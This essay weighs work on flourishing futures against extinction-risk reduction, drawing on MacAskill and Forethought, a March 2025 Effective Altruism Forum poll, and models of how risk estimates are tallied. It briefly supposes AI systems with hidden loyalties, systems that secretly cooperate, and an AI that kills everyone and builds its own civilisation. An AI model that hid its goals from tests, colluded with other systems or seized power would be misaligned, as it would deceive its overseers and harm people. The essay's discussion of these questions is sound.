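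Suppose the shortfall in flourishing is 36 times as large a problem as extinction risk and ten times as neglected, and that two projects to address it differ only in tractability. Research on which values AI systems should have is a tenth as tractable as work on survival, and a treaty on space settlement is a thousandth as tractable. The research is then 36 times as valuable as work on survival, while the treaty is about a third as valuable. Anyone who used a single average tractability for all work on flourishing would recommend both projects or neither.

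Existing demand can also multiply the effect of work on survival. If a campaign about engineered plagues released only a thousandth of that $1 trillion, it would raise $1 billion. An equally skilful campaign about distant galaxies might raise nothing, so a fair estimate of tractability has to include this leverage. But sceptics can also double-count if they treat the difficulty of persuading people and the need for regulation as fully separate obstacles, since regulation is hard mainly because it requires persuasion.

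### What the proposals would change

MacAskill accepts that his case depends on whether there are good things to do. He lists some in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), but warns that he has not examined them deeply and expects many to prove misguided or even harmful. The table shows what several of them would change and how anyone could tell whether the change had happened.

| Proposal | What it would change | What people could check within years | What would stay uncertain |
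|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups | Whether a small group could seize power | How systems respond in tests | Whether a system has a hidden loyalty |
| A treaty clause requiring international agreement before anyone leaves the solar system | Who gets other star systems | Whether states adopt it | Whether a dominant state would obey it |
| Expiry dates on major new laws and institutions | How long early mistakes last | Whether legislatures make changes at renewal | Whether later decisions are wiser |
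| Limits on new chips and power stations | How much time people have to react to AI | How many each country builds | How fast software improves in secret |
| Ratings of how well AI advisers inform people | The quality of beliefs and decisions | Accuracy and users' understanding | Whether better advice leads to better values |

It is much easier to see whether a measure to steer long-run values exists than whether it improves the distant future. Work on extinction has a similar problem, since nobody can observe a disaster that didn't happen. But a stockpile of masks almost certainly lowers the risk if it has any effect, whereas a reform of institutions could make the future better or worse. If a reform has a 55 per cent chance of adding one point of value and a 45 per cent chance of removing one, its expected gain is a tenth of a point. Uncertainty about the direction of an effect can therefore,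 by itself, cut the expected gain to a tenth of what it would be if the reform were certain to help.

The treaty clause, which Ord suggested, illustrates what MacAskill and Trammell call pulling the rope sideways, or seeking changes that nobody opposes. States might accept it today because few experts expect rapid space settlement within 10 to 30 years, but that is also a reason to doubt it would hold. Resources within the solar system could give a country a billion times the energy Earth receives from the Sun, and a state about to gain that much would have strong reason to ignore the clause. Precedents may still matter, since a 2015 US law already lets citizens own what they extract from asteroids.

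Agreements with expiry dates have a better record. The founders of Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the US. Negotiations for a permanent settlement began five years later, and it took effect four years after that. However, powerful groups may spend heavily on influence each time an agreement comes up for renewal. Expiry dates also fail if a regime can design its own subjects, because those subjects would renew any agreement.

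Voting reform gives reason to doubt that long-run values are easy to steer. Researchers have spent decades showing that other methods represent voters better than choosing a single candidate by plurality, but MacAskill knows of no major institution that has adopted their findings to a significant degree. MacAskill's own lesson is that decision procedures are hard to change because they distribute power, so the ones chosen early for new institutions may last. Both lessons seem right. Resistance to change lowers the value of reforming old institutions and raises the value of designing new ones well, but the chance to design a new institution is brief, and somebody has to notice it.

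The proposal to give AI systems good values, as well as making them controllable, depends less on governments. Forethought argues that such systems would give better advice if humans stayed in charge and might treat people and resources better if humans lost control. MacAskill qualifies the second claim in a note, since a world that failed to control its AI would probably have failed to give it good values too. He also expects companies to prefer predictable systems that avoid controversy. Tests can show what a system says about moral questions, but its answers may not reveal the goals it would pursue if it had real power.

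### The March 2025 poll

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, held its *Existential Choices Debate Week* from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users voted on whether reducing "the chance of our extinction" was a better use of extra work than "increasing the value of futures where we survive". According to *Announcing*, the notice of the event, they voted by placing their picture on a front-page banner with an axis from "strong disagree" to "strong agree", and could attach a comment.

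Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, defined three terms. Extra work meant the best use of the next talented person or funder with no preference between preventing extinction and improving the future. "Our" extinction meant the end of all intelligent life from Earth, not just of humans. Improving the future meant doing so by some means other than preventing extinction.

The organisers' round-up, *Best of*, presents the final vote as an image. The comments are more useful than a total would be, because voters were not all answering the same question. Under the vote's definition of extinction, an AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would not have caused extinction. MacAskill pointed out that most AI safety work therefore counted as improving the future, and he expected few people who understood the statement to agree with it. Owen Cotton-Barratt used the definition and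 voted against the statement partly because he wanted more work on AI risk. Another voter ignored the definition and agreed fairly strongly. Two people who wanted the same AI safety research could therefore vote on opposite sides.

Voters also disagreed widely about the chance of extinction. In the *Discussion Thread*, one put the chance of total extinction this century at about 1 per cent, while another put the chance of extinction within five years above 50 per cent. If F is 10 per cent, the second figure cuts the ratio of sizes to 9, which a tractability penalty of 100 could outweigh.

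Many who favoured extinction work cited tractability. One thought improving good futures was probably more important "but much less tractable", and several said they couldn't see how anyone would deliberately change the distant future. Voters on the other side said that good futures were neglected, that total extinction was very unlikely, or that survival might bring more suffering than happiness. These users chose to take part, so their views show which arguments persuade people in that community, not how tractable either problem is.

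One sceptical voter said they would change their mind if someone could name projects from 20 years ago that aimed specifically at the future and still mattered. Abolition, women's suffrage and civil rights, which MacAskill cites for another purpose, show that campaigns can change values for generations. But the victims in all three cases were alive and could protest, and none of the campaigns depended on a forecast about the distant future. AI safety is a closer match, since a few people began working on it long before the systems they feared existed. However, it concerns survival as much as flourishing, and its final effect is unknown.

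### Who would join?

Several voters also argued that far more people will cooperate to prevent extinction than to bring about a particular kind of future. Nearly every religion, party and government has a reason to keep people alive, but they disagree about what people should do with their lives, and one group's success in spreading its values can be another's defeat. One voter argued that if utilitarians gain an extra 5 per cent of the universe for their aims, everyone else has 5 per cent less.

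This objection partly repeats the low-demand argument, but it adds that people who expect to lose will resist, whereas people who care little about an issue only fail to help. Those who expect to lose may also trust a movement less on issues where it needs their support. In *jackva's quick takes*, the forum user jackva thought the debate week itself carried this danger, arguing that weighing extinction against other losses in public would alienate people whose support would serve both aims. jackva also argued that few projects fall predictably on one side of the question, so an answer would change little.

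Some proposals serve both aims. Preventing a pandemic that stops short of extinction saves lives now, and MacAskill argues that it may also protect democracies and keep people trusting and open-minded. Another contributor to the debate week thought mixed-purpose projects offered the most leverage, more than those that improve the future without making survival more likely. The coalition objection has little force against these projects, because people can support democracy or honest AI advisers without believing in a theory of the best future.

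However, the two aims sometimes conflict. A single international project to build superintelligence might be safer than a race, but it would create one extremely powerful organisation. MacAskill thinks such plans look worse to someone who cares about flourishing, as do restrictions that keep useful AI from most people for fear that the systems might secretly cooperate. He prefers plans that divide power within the leading country or among several democracies. How a person weighs the two problems affects these choices, so jackva's claim that an answer has little practical value goes too far.

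MacAskill proposes addressing conflict by looking for gains that all sides can share. Suppose a country has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race for superintelligence and would get nothing if it lost. A guaranteed 80 per cent of the benefits has the same expected size but is far better for the country, because the last fifth would add little to the enormous wealth it would already have. This argument works for wealth and security, but it is less convincing for groups whose values give them an unlimited use for resources, since they would have more reason to gamble.

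### Utopias, viatopia and the next improvement

A utopian project chooses one vision of a good future and tries to impose it on everyone. The people in charge may be wrong about that vision, and they have a motive to silence anyone who says so. The product model makes such a project look rational. In the toy model with five dimensions, the expected value of the future is more than five times higher when the scores match, and a single ruler who decided everything might make them match. Even if that ruler's average score were 0.36 instead of 0.5, the expected value would be as high as with many separate decision-makers.

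MacAskill finds this argument intriguing but says that the terrible record of centralised power calls for great care. The result also depends on the assumption that a ruler who is right about one thing is right about everything. A ruler who is wise about growth but cruel to digital minds would bring back most of the loss, and nobody would be able to object.

MacAskill gives similar reasons for caution about any effort to put "responsible" people in power, including oneself. Projects that others also want are more likely to succeed. People who didn't know which group they would belong to would choose to enlarge the total rather than one group's share. And those who gain power may become corrupt, change their aims or discover that they never knew their own motives. He doesn't think these reasons are decisive, since many admired movements needed decades to build influence, but he favours strategies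 that spread power and let better arguments win.

One voter observed that a vision of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably look bad now, and preferred to make sure there is a future. Another wanted to leave the choice to wiser successors. A related view is that people should improve the present instead of aiming at an ideal. People don't need a theory of the best society to see that less disease or cruelty is better, and they can observe the results and correct their mistakes. One voter thought it was unrealistic to try to influence the long-run trajectory, but would have voted the other way if ordinary work on global health and animal welfare had counted as improving the future.

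Focusing on improving the present is a good defence against fanaticism, but it can miss decisions that are hard to reverse. For example, owning AI systems as software may be convenient for everyone who has a vote today. If the systems turn out to be conscious, people may by then be used to the arrangement and depend on it. MacAskill and Trammell therefore suggest working on small, present versions of later problems. Rules for asteroid mining could set precedents for the ownership of star systems, and decisions about the values of today's AI could guide those about superintelligence. Such work has some of the advantages of ordinary reform, since people can see early results.

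Viatopia, MacAskill's goal of a society that can find its own way to a near-best future, also doesn't require choosing that future in advance. People with different ideals could support the conditions it needs. It may also be easier to reach. Forethought argues that a good enough method of reflection is probably a broader target than a good enough set of values, because a slightly faulty method may correct itself, while people with slightly faulty values will probably try to preserve them.

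Viatopia requires decisions about who may take part, which threats to forbid and how much power the enforcers should have, and a mistake in any of these could last. MacAskill treats it as an open question whether particular designs for society would be viatopias. Expiry dates and divided power help because they don't depend on getting the design right the first time. But a society that keeps every important decision open may also find it harder to ban dangerous technology or to stop rivals from claiming most of space first.

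## Does one combined tally make risk estimates harder to compare?

Someone can object to listing the flourishing shortfall beside extinction even if they accept that the shortfall is large and that people can reduce it. The objection is that merging the probability of extinction and the size of a shortfall into one figure hides what each author estimated, so readers can no longer compare risk estimates from different authors.

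### Why the losses do not add up

In the standard example, civilisation has a 20 per cent chance of not surviving this century and, if it survives, a future worth 90 per cent less than the best feasible one. Adding the two percentages gives an impossible loss of 110 per cent. The correct method multiplies the 0.8 chance of survival by the 0.1 of the value that would remain, which gives 0.08, so the expected loss is 92 per cent of the value of the best feasible future.

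There is no unique way to divide those 92 points between the two problems. Ending the risk to survival first raises the future's value from 8 points to 10, and ending the shortfall then adds 90. Ending the shortfall first raises the value from 8 to 80, and ending the risk to survival then adds 20. The risk to survival therefore accounts for either 2 points of the loss or 20, and no fact about the world decides which. The 18-point difference is the product of the two losses (0.2 × 0.9), and recovering it requires ending both problems.

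Showing the two losses in a bar chart requires a convention for dividing the total between them. Averaging each loss over the two orders of counting assigns 11 points to the risk to survival and 81 to the shortfall. Dividing the total in proportion to the logarithms of the two factors assigns about 8 and 84. Both methods are reasonable, but neither adds information about the risks.

Lists of extinction risks have the same flaw in a milder form. Independent risks of 2 and 3 per cent combine to 4.94 per cent, so adding them overstates the total by only 0.06 of a percentage point, which authors can safely ignore. The error becomes serious when a list includes a loss as large as 90 per cent.

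The order in which the problems are solved also changes how much larger the shortfall looks. The earlier ratio of 36 compares solving each problem while the other remains unsolved. If the other is already solved, fixing the shortfall gains 90 points and eliminating extinction risk gains 20, a ratio of only 4.5. With S at 99 per cent and F at 1 per cent, the ratio falls from 9,801 to 99. The shortfall is larger on both calculations whenever F is below S, so the ranking does not change. But an author who reports only the ratio should say which comparison it describes.

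### What a figure of 16 per cent can mean

Two forecasters can both put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at 16 per cent and still disagree about which catastrophe is more likely. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of a permanent and nearly worthless dystopia, and Ben reverses those figures. Ana's expected death toll from extinction is 1.2 billion, and Ben's is 80 million. She would probably spend more on vaccines and shelters, and he would spend more on preventing anyone from seizing absolute power. The average of their totals is also 16 per cent, which hides this disagreement.

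Published estimates differ in the same way, and also in the periods they cover. As Greaves notes, writers do not use "existential catastrophe" uniformly. The table includes a survey from an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, published by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom in 2008, and odds from a 2003 book by the astronomer Martin Rees. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated the risk from separate scenarios in 2015. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* gives the median answers of non-experts from an online survey of 395 people in the United States.

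| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced forecasters, cited by MacAskill | 1% | Extinction |
| Metaculus, cited by MacAskill | 4% | Extinction |
| *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* | 5% | Human extinction within 100 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | 19% | Human extinction by 2100 |
| Ord (2020) | 16% | Extinction, or another loss that leaves very little of humanity's potential |
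| Forethought's two-factor model (2025) | 1–35% | A future that by 2100 is bound to be of near-zero value |
| Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) | 0.00003–5% | Single scenarios that could eventually cause irreversible collapse |
| Rees (2003) | 50% | Collapse of civilisation by 2100 |
| *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) | At least as likely as extinction | Lock-in this century, good or bad |
| Forethought's two-factor model (2025) | 50–99% | The size of the shortfall if civilisation survives |

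Sorting these rows by the middle column would be a mistake. Ord's category is broader than the Oxford survey's, yet his figure is lower, because different people made the two estimates from different evidence. Lock-in includes good outcomes, so a high chance of it isn't necessarily bad.

Extinction estimates for different periods can at least be converted to annual rates. Respondents to the American survey put the chance of human extinction at 1 per cent within 50 years, 5 per cent within 100 and 20 per cent within 500. If the risk is constant within each period, those answers imply about 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04 per cent a year. The shortfall in the last row has no comparable annual rate, and it could be 90 per cent whichever of the other estimates is right.

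### Whose values are in the number?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp object that the dominant approach to existential risk mixes the study of extinction with longtermist ethics and relies on ambiguous definitions. They propose studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. In the 2024 version, they write that the usual definition depends on utilitarian, longtermist and transhumanist (in favor of using technology to enhance human beings) assumptions that do not represent most people's values. They think this is undemocratic in a field where people often speak of humanity as a whole.

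Their objection is stronger for a flourishing shortfall than for a permanent tyranny, which almost everyone would call a disaster. Only some moral theories imply that a happy and peaceful solar system is a near-total loss. Readers can apply their own ethics to a separate extinction estimate, but they cannot recover Ana's 15 per cent from a combined 16.

Separate tallies still involve ethical judgments. Somebody has to decide which dangers to study, and a government choosing between preventing a plague and preventing a coup needs a view about how bad each would be. Separate tallies can, however, let readers see where that view enters the analysis.

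*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, which covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people consider preventing extinction a priority for society. This does not show that they would give the same priority to preventing a future in which civilisation survives but falls short of its potential. Even people who follow the debate understand the term "existential risk" differently. In one online discussion, a commenter said that its plain English meaning would intuitively include social collapse, but probably not a future in which humanity never expands beyond the solar system.

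### Where the line falls

Any category broader than extinction needs a line between ruined futures and the rest. In Forethought's two-factor model, the line is within 0.1 points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100. Bostrom requires a "drastic" loss. Ord deliberately leaves his threshold vague, saying only that most of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested counting a lock-in as an existential catastrophe if it leaves the world less than 10 per cent as good as it would otherwise have been.

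Suppose a forecaster has the following beliefs about the future:

- a 2 per cent chance of extinction, worth 0;
- a 3 per cent chance of a future worth 0.05;
- a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 1;
- a 15 per cent chance of a future worth 8;
- a 40 per cent chance of a future worth 30;
- a 30 per cent chance of a future worth 70.

The future's expected value is then about 34. The table shows how much risk the forecaster would report under different definitions.

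| What counts as a catastrophe | Reported risk |
|---|---|
| Extinction only | 2% |
| Any future within 0.1 points of zero | 5% |
| Less than 10% of a world without lock-in, if that world is worth 70 | 15% |
| Less than 10% of a world without lock-in, if that world is worth 100 | 30% |
| Loss of at least half the expected value, the lower of Greaves's thresholds | 30% |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row. Two people who adopt the 10 per cent rule can still report figures that differ by a factor of two, because the rule does not specify the value of a world without lock-in. The expected future falls 66 points short of the best feasible one, and 37 of those points come from futures worth 30 and 70, which no row includes. The tally needs a separate entry for flourishing shortfalls to show that loss.

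Under the 0.1-point rule, an event that locks in a fall from 0.2 to 0.05 counts as a failure to survive, although it destroys far less value than the severe drift the rule counts as survival.

Some of the awkward cases may not need their own category. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a forum post, proposes classing civilisations that collapse or stagnate and never recover enough to leave Earth as premature extinctions. Most of the loss comes from their dying out much earlier than a spacefaring civilisation would. This would make a tally easier to read, but it doesn't help with value drift, since a civilisation can settle billions of star systems and last as long as physics allows while wasting almost all of those systems.

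### Can anyone check the forecasts?

Forecasters show their skill by making predictions that others can score. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't, so lower scores are better. If humanity is still alive in 2100, someone who put the risk of extinction at 16 per cent will score 0.0256, and someone who put it at 1 per cent will score 0.0001. This would be weak evidence about who was right, because survival was likely on both forecasts, and it should raise the odds in favour of the second forecaster by only about 18 per cent. If humanity is extinct, nobody can score the forecasts. But people who forecast extinction can build a record on smaller events of a similar kind, such as epidemics and wars.

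A forecast of value-eroding drift is much harder to score. The judges in 2100 would have to measure their civilisation against the best feasible future, which nobody has seen, and establish that the loss was permanent. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article from the emerging-technology think tank IEET, points out that on the usual definition a civilisation crippled for millions or billions of years has not suffered an existential catastrophe if it then recovers. A forecast of permanent loss could therefore stay unresolved for that long. The article also argues that no "facts of the matter" can settle disputes about what "potential" means.

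Any drift in values would also have shaped the judges. If the population of 2100 consisted of workers who wanted only repetitive labour, they might report that their values were excellent.

Combining the forecasts also prevents people from scoring the extinction part. If people are alive in 2100, they can score Ana's 15 per cent and Ben's 1 per cent for extinction. They cannot score the combined 16 per cent that each reported, because it includes a dystopia they may be living in without recognising it.

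Forecasters could instead predict observable things, such as whether one country will own more than half the world's computing power in 2050, or whether elections in a given list of countries will still change who governs. These forecasts would resolve on time and show who understands politics and technology. Getting from such facts to the value of the distant future would still take judgement. An estimate for drift therefore deserves less trust than one for extinction, even when both are given to the same decimal place, but this doesn't make drift less likely or less serious.

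### Two clusters and one number

Thresholds would cause no trouble if hardly any futures lay near them. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a future worth between 0 and 1 and an 80 per cent chance of one worth between 88 and 92. Any threshold between 1 and 88 then gives a risk of 20 per cent. Raising every good future from 90 to 92 would add 1.6 points of expected value, while ending the risk would add about 18. A separate entry for the shortfall would therefore add little to the single probability.

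*Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe is very strongly bimodal, with one cluster of possible futures near zero and another at some high value, and no action can move the future out of both clusters. Getting from Dichotomy to Maxipok also requires that people can change the total probability of the bad cluster, and that moving a future within a cluster matters very little compared with moving it from one to the other.

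MacAskill and Assadi also state Maxipok precisely, as the claim that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. "Near-best" could mean achieving 90 per cent of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" could mean 88 per cent.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this changes the subject. Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be more or less useful than its rivals but can't be false. The commenter argued that anyone who wants people to give it up should offer a better guide to action, not just examples in which it fails. The commenter also found a weaker version of Dichotomy more plausible, in which *most* lock-ins that predictably lead away from the best outcomes leave the world less than a tenth as good. This allows exceptions, such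 as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

This is a fair defence of the rule. If following Maxipok gains one point in each of nineteen decisions and loses four in the twentieth, it is still 15 points ahead. But people can do better if they can recognise the twentieth decision in advance, which sometimes takes only a rough estimate of how much permanent loss a safety measure would cause.

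The three main arguments for Dichotomy are convergence, a ceiling on value, and the idea that the best uses of resources far surpass the rest. Each faces serious objections, and uncertainty about whether the arguments succeed also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who gives equal credence to the two-cluster picture above and to a picture in which every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely should assign a 43.5 per cent chance to the future being worth between 1 and 88. Where the threshold is set and how large the shortfall is would then matter again.

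*Beyond Existential Risk* warns that this argument is too quick. If the best futures would be far better in the case where Dichotomy is true, that case would dominate the expected value, and a person should act as though it were true. Whether they would be better depends on how to compare amounts of value across moral theories. The paper considers several methods:

- make all theories agree on the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes;
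- make them agree on the gap between the best outcome and one worth nothing, or between the worst and one worth nothing;
- make them agree on how much value varies across all possible outcomes;
- make them agree on a fixed comparison, such as the actual world against the same world with one more stubbed toe.

None of these methods makes the best futures better on a theory with a low ceiling on value than on a theory without one. The last two do make them better on the theory that the best uses of resources far surpass the rest, which supports Dichotomy. But suppose a person gives 10 per cent credence to a theory on which the best uses are 1,000 times as good as typical ones, 1 per cent to a factor of 100,000, and 0.1 per cent to a factor of 10 billion. These theories contribute 100, 1,000 and 10 million to the expected value. Each more extreme theory contributes more than the one before,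 and if the series continues, the total has no limit. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that such methods give too much weight to theories on which the best outcomes are extremely good.

### What a tally without a common unit leaves out

If Dichotomy is false, leaving the shortfall off the tally also has a drawback. The earlier example of a world government, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Strong World Government, removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction but permanently loses 5 per cent of value. A tally of existential catastrophes includes the reduction in extinction risk but omits the lost value, because a 5 per cent loss is not drastic by any definition. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, describes the result as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

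MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action x into two parts:

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b),

where P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if civilisation avoids it. The subscript b marks the baseline, in which the decision-maker wastes the time or money available. The first term is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. In Strong World Government, P rises from 0.99 to 1 and K falls from 100 to 95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 100, or 1 point. The trajectory impact is 1 × (−5), so the government makes the future 4 points worse overall.

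With both effects in the same unit, we can ask what would change the decision. The government would be worth forming if the risk it removed were above 5 per cent, or if the risk were 1 per cent and the loss of value had less than a 20 per cent chance of persisting and would otherwise fade quickly. The conclusion doesn't necessarily depend on giving weight to future people. A 1 per cent risk to 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If the government also made the rest of those people's lives 5 per cent worse, the loss would be equivalent to 400 million lives.

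The formula doesn't settle how to divide the loss. For an action that ends both the 20 per cent risk and the 90 per cent shortfall, it gives an existential impact of 2 points and a trajectory impact of 90. These are the same figures as for ending the risk first, so all 18 points that depend on solving both problems go to the trajectory column. An author could equally well have defined the terms the other way round. The choice barely matters for small changes. In Strong World Government, the other order would give 0.95 and −4.95 instead of 1 and −5.

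The threshold for catastrophe also affects the split between existential and trajectory impact, but it should not affect the total. Suppose civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and, if it survives, an even chance of severe drift, worth 2, or a better future, worth 18. A reform that lowers the chance of severe drift from 50 to 40 per cent raises the future's expected value by 1.28 points. If severe drift counts as survival, the whole gain is trajectory impact. If it counts as a catastrophe, the whole gain is existential impact, but the formula gives 1.44 points because it treats every catastrophe as worth zero. The error of 0.16 points is small here, but it grows as the definition of catastrophe expands to include better futures.

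### Separate columns

These calculations are a reason to report the two kinds of impact side by side. Each project in the next table starts from an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and an expected value of 10 if civilisation avoids it.

| Project | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of protective masks | 81% | 10 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
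| Treaty on space settlement | 80% | 10.5 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Permanent authoritarian control of laboratories | 82% | 9.5 | +0.20 | −0.41 | −0.21 |

A tally of existential risk alone would rank the control of laboratories first. The total shows that the project does harm overall, but a reader needs the other columns to see that it saves lives and damages society. Someone who thought the damage would last only a generation could replace the trajectory figure and keep the rest.

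Estimates of the risks themselves could follow the same pattern. One column would give the probability of extinction by a stated date, which people can partly check. Another would give the probability of a surviving but ruined civilisation and state the threshold for "ruined". A third would give the expected value of the remaining futures and state the moral view behind the scale. Readers could then see that Ana and Ben differ in the first two columns, even if both calculated the same value from all three. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) already distinguishes extinction risk from the broader category of existential risk.

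MacAskill and Assadi propose that people who care about the long term work on a different list, of "grand challenges". These are events in which people's choices could change the expected value of the future by a thousandth or more. In the standard example, where the future is worth 8 points, a decision would qualify if it raised S from 80 to 80.08 per cent or F from 10 to 10.01 per cent. Making this list doesn't require separating catastrophes from disappointments. But Forethought's own range for F is 1 to 50 per cent, so nobody can verify a change of a thousandth by calculating the value of the future before and after. People can sometimes estimate the proportional change directly, as with the 5 per cent loss under the world government, though that figure is also a guess.

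Separate columns also leave readers to do the multiplication, and there is evidence that people are bad at this. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025) reports a study in which 2,072 participants allocated resources among several risks. The chance of surviving all the risks is the product of the chances of surviving each one. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90 and 50 per cent, the chance of surviving both is 45 per cent. Adding five points to the first raises this to 47.5 per cent, while adding five to the second raises it to 49.5. More effort should therefore go to the risk people are less likely to survive, if both respond equally well to it. Participants responded sensibly to how much an investment would reduce a risk, but they put too little into the risks with the lowest chance of survival. Emphasising the survival probabilities did not correct the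 mistake.

S and F also form a product, and F is usually the smaller factor. The study concerned threats to survival, so it is not direct evidence about flourishing. But if people make the same mistake with flourishing, readers who see S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent in separate columns will give the shortfall too little attention. Adding a final column with the combined expected value, while keeping the separate estimates beside it, would save them from having to multiply.
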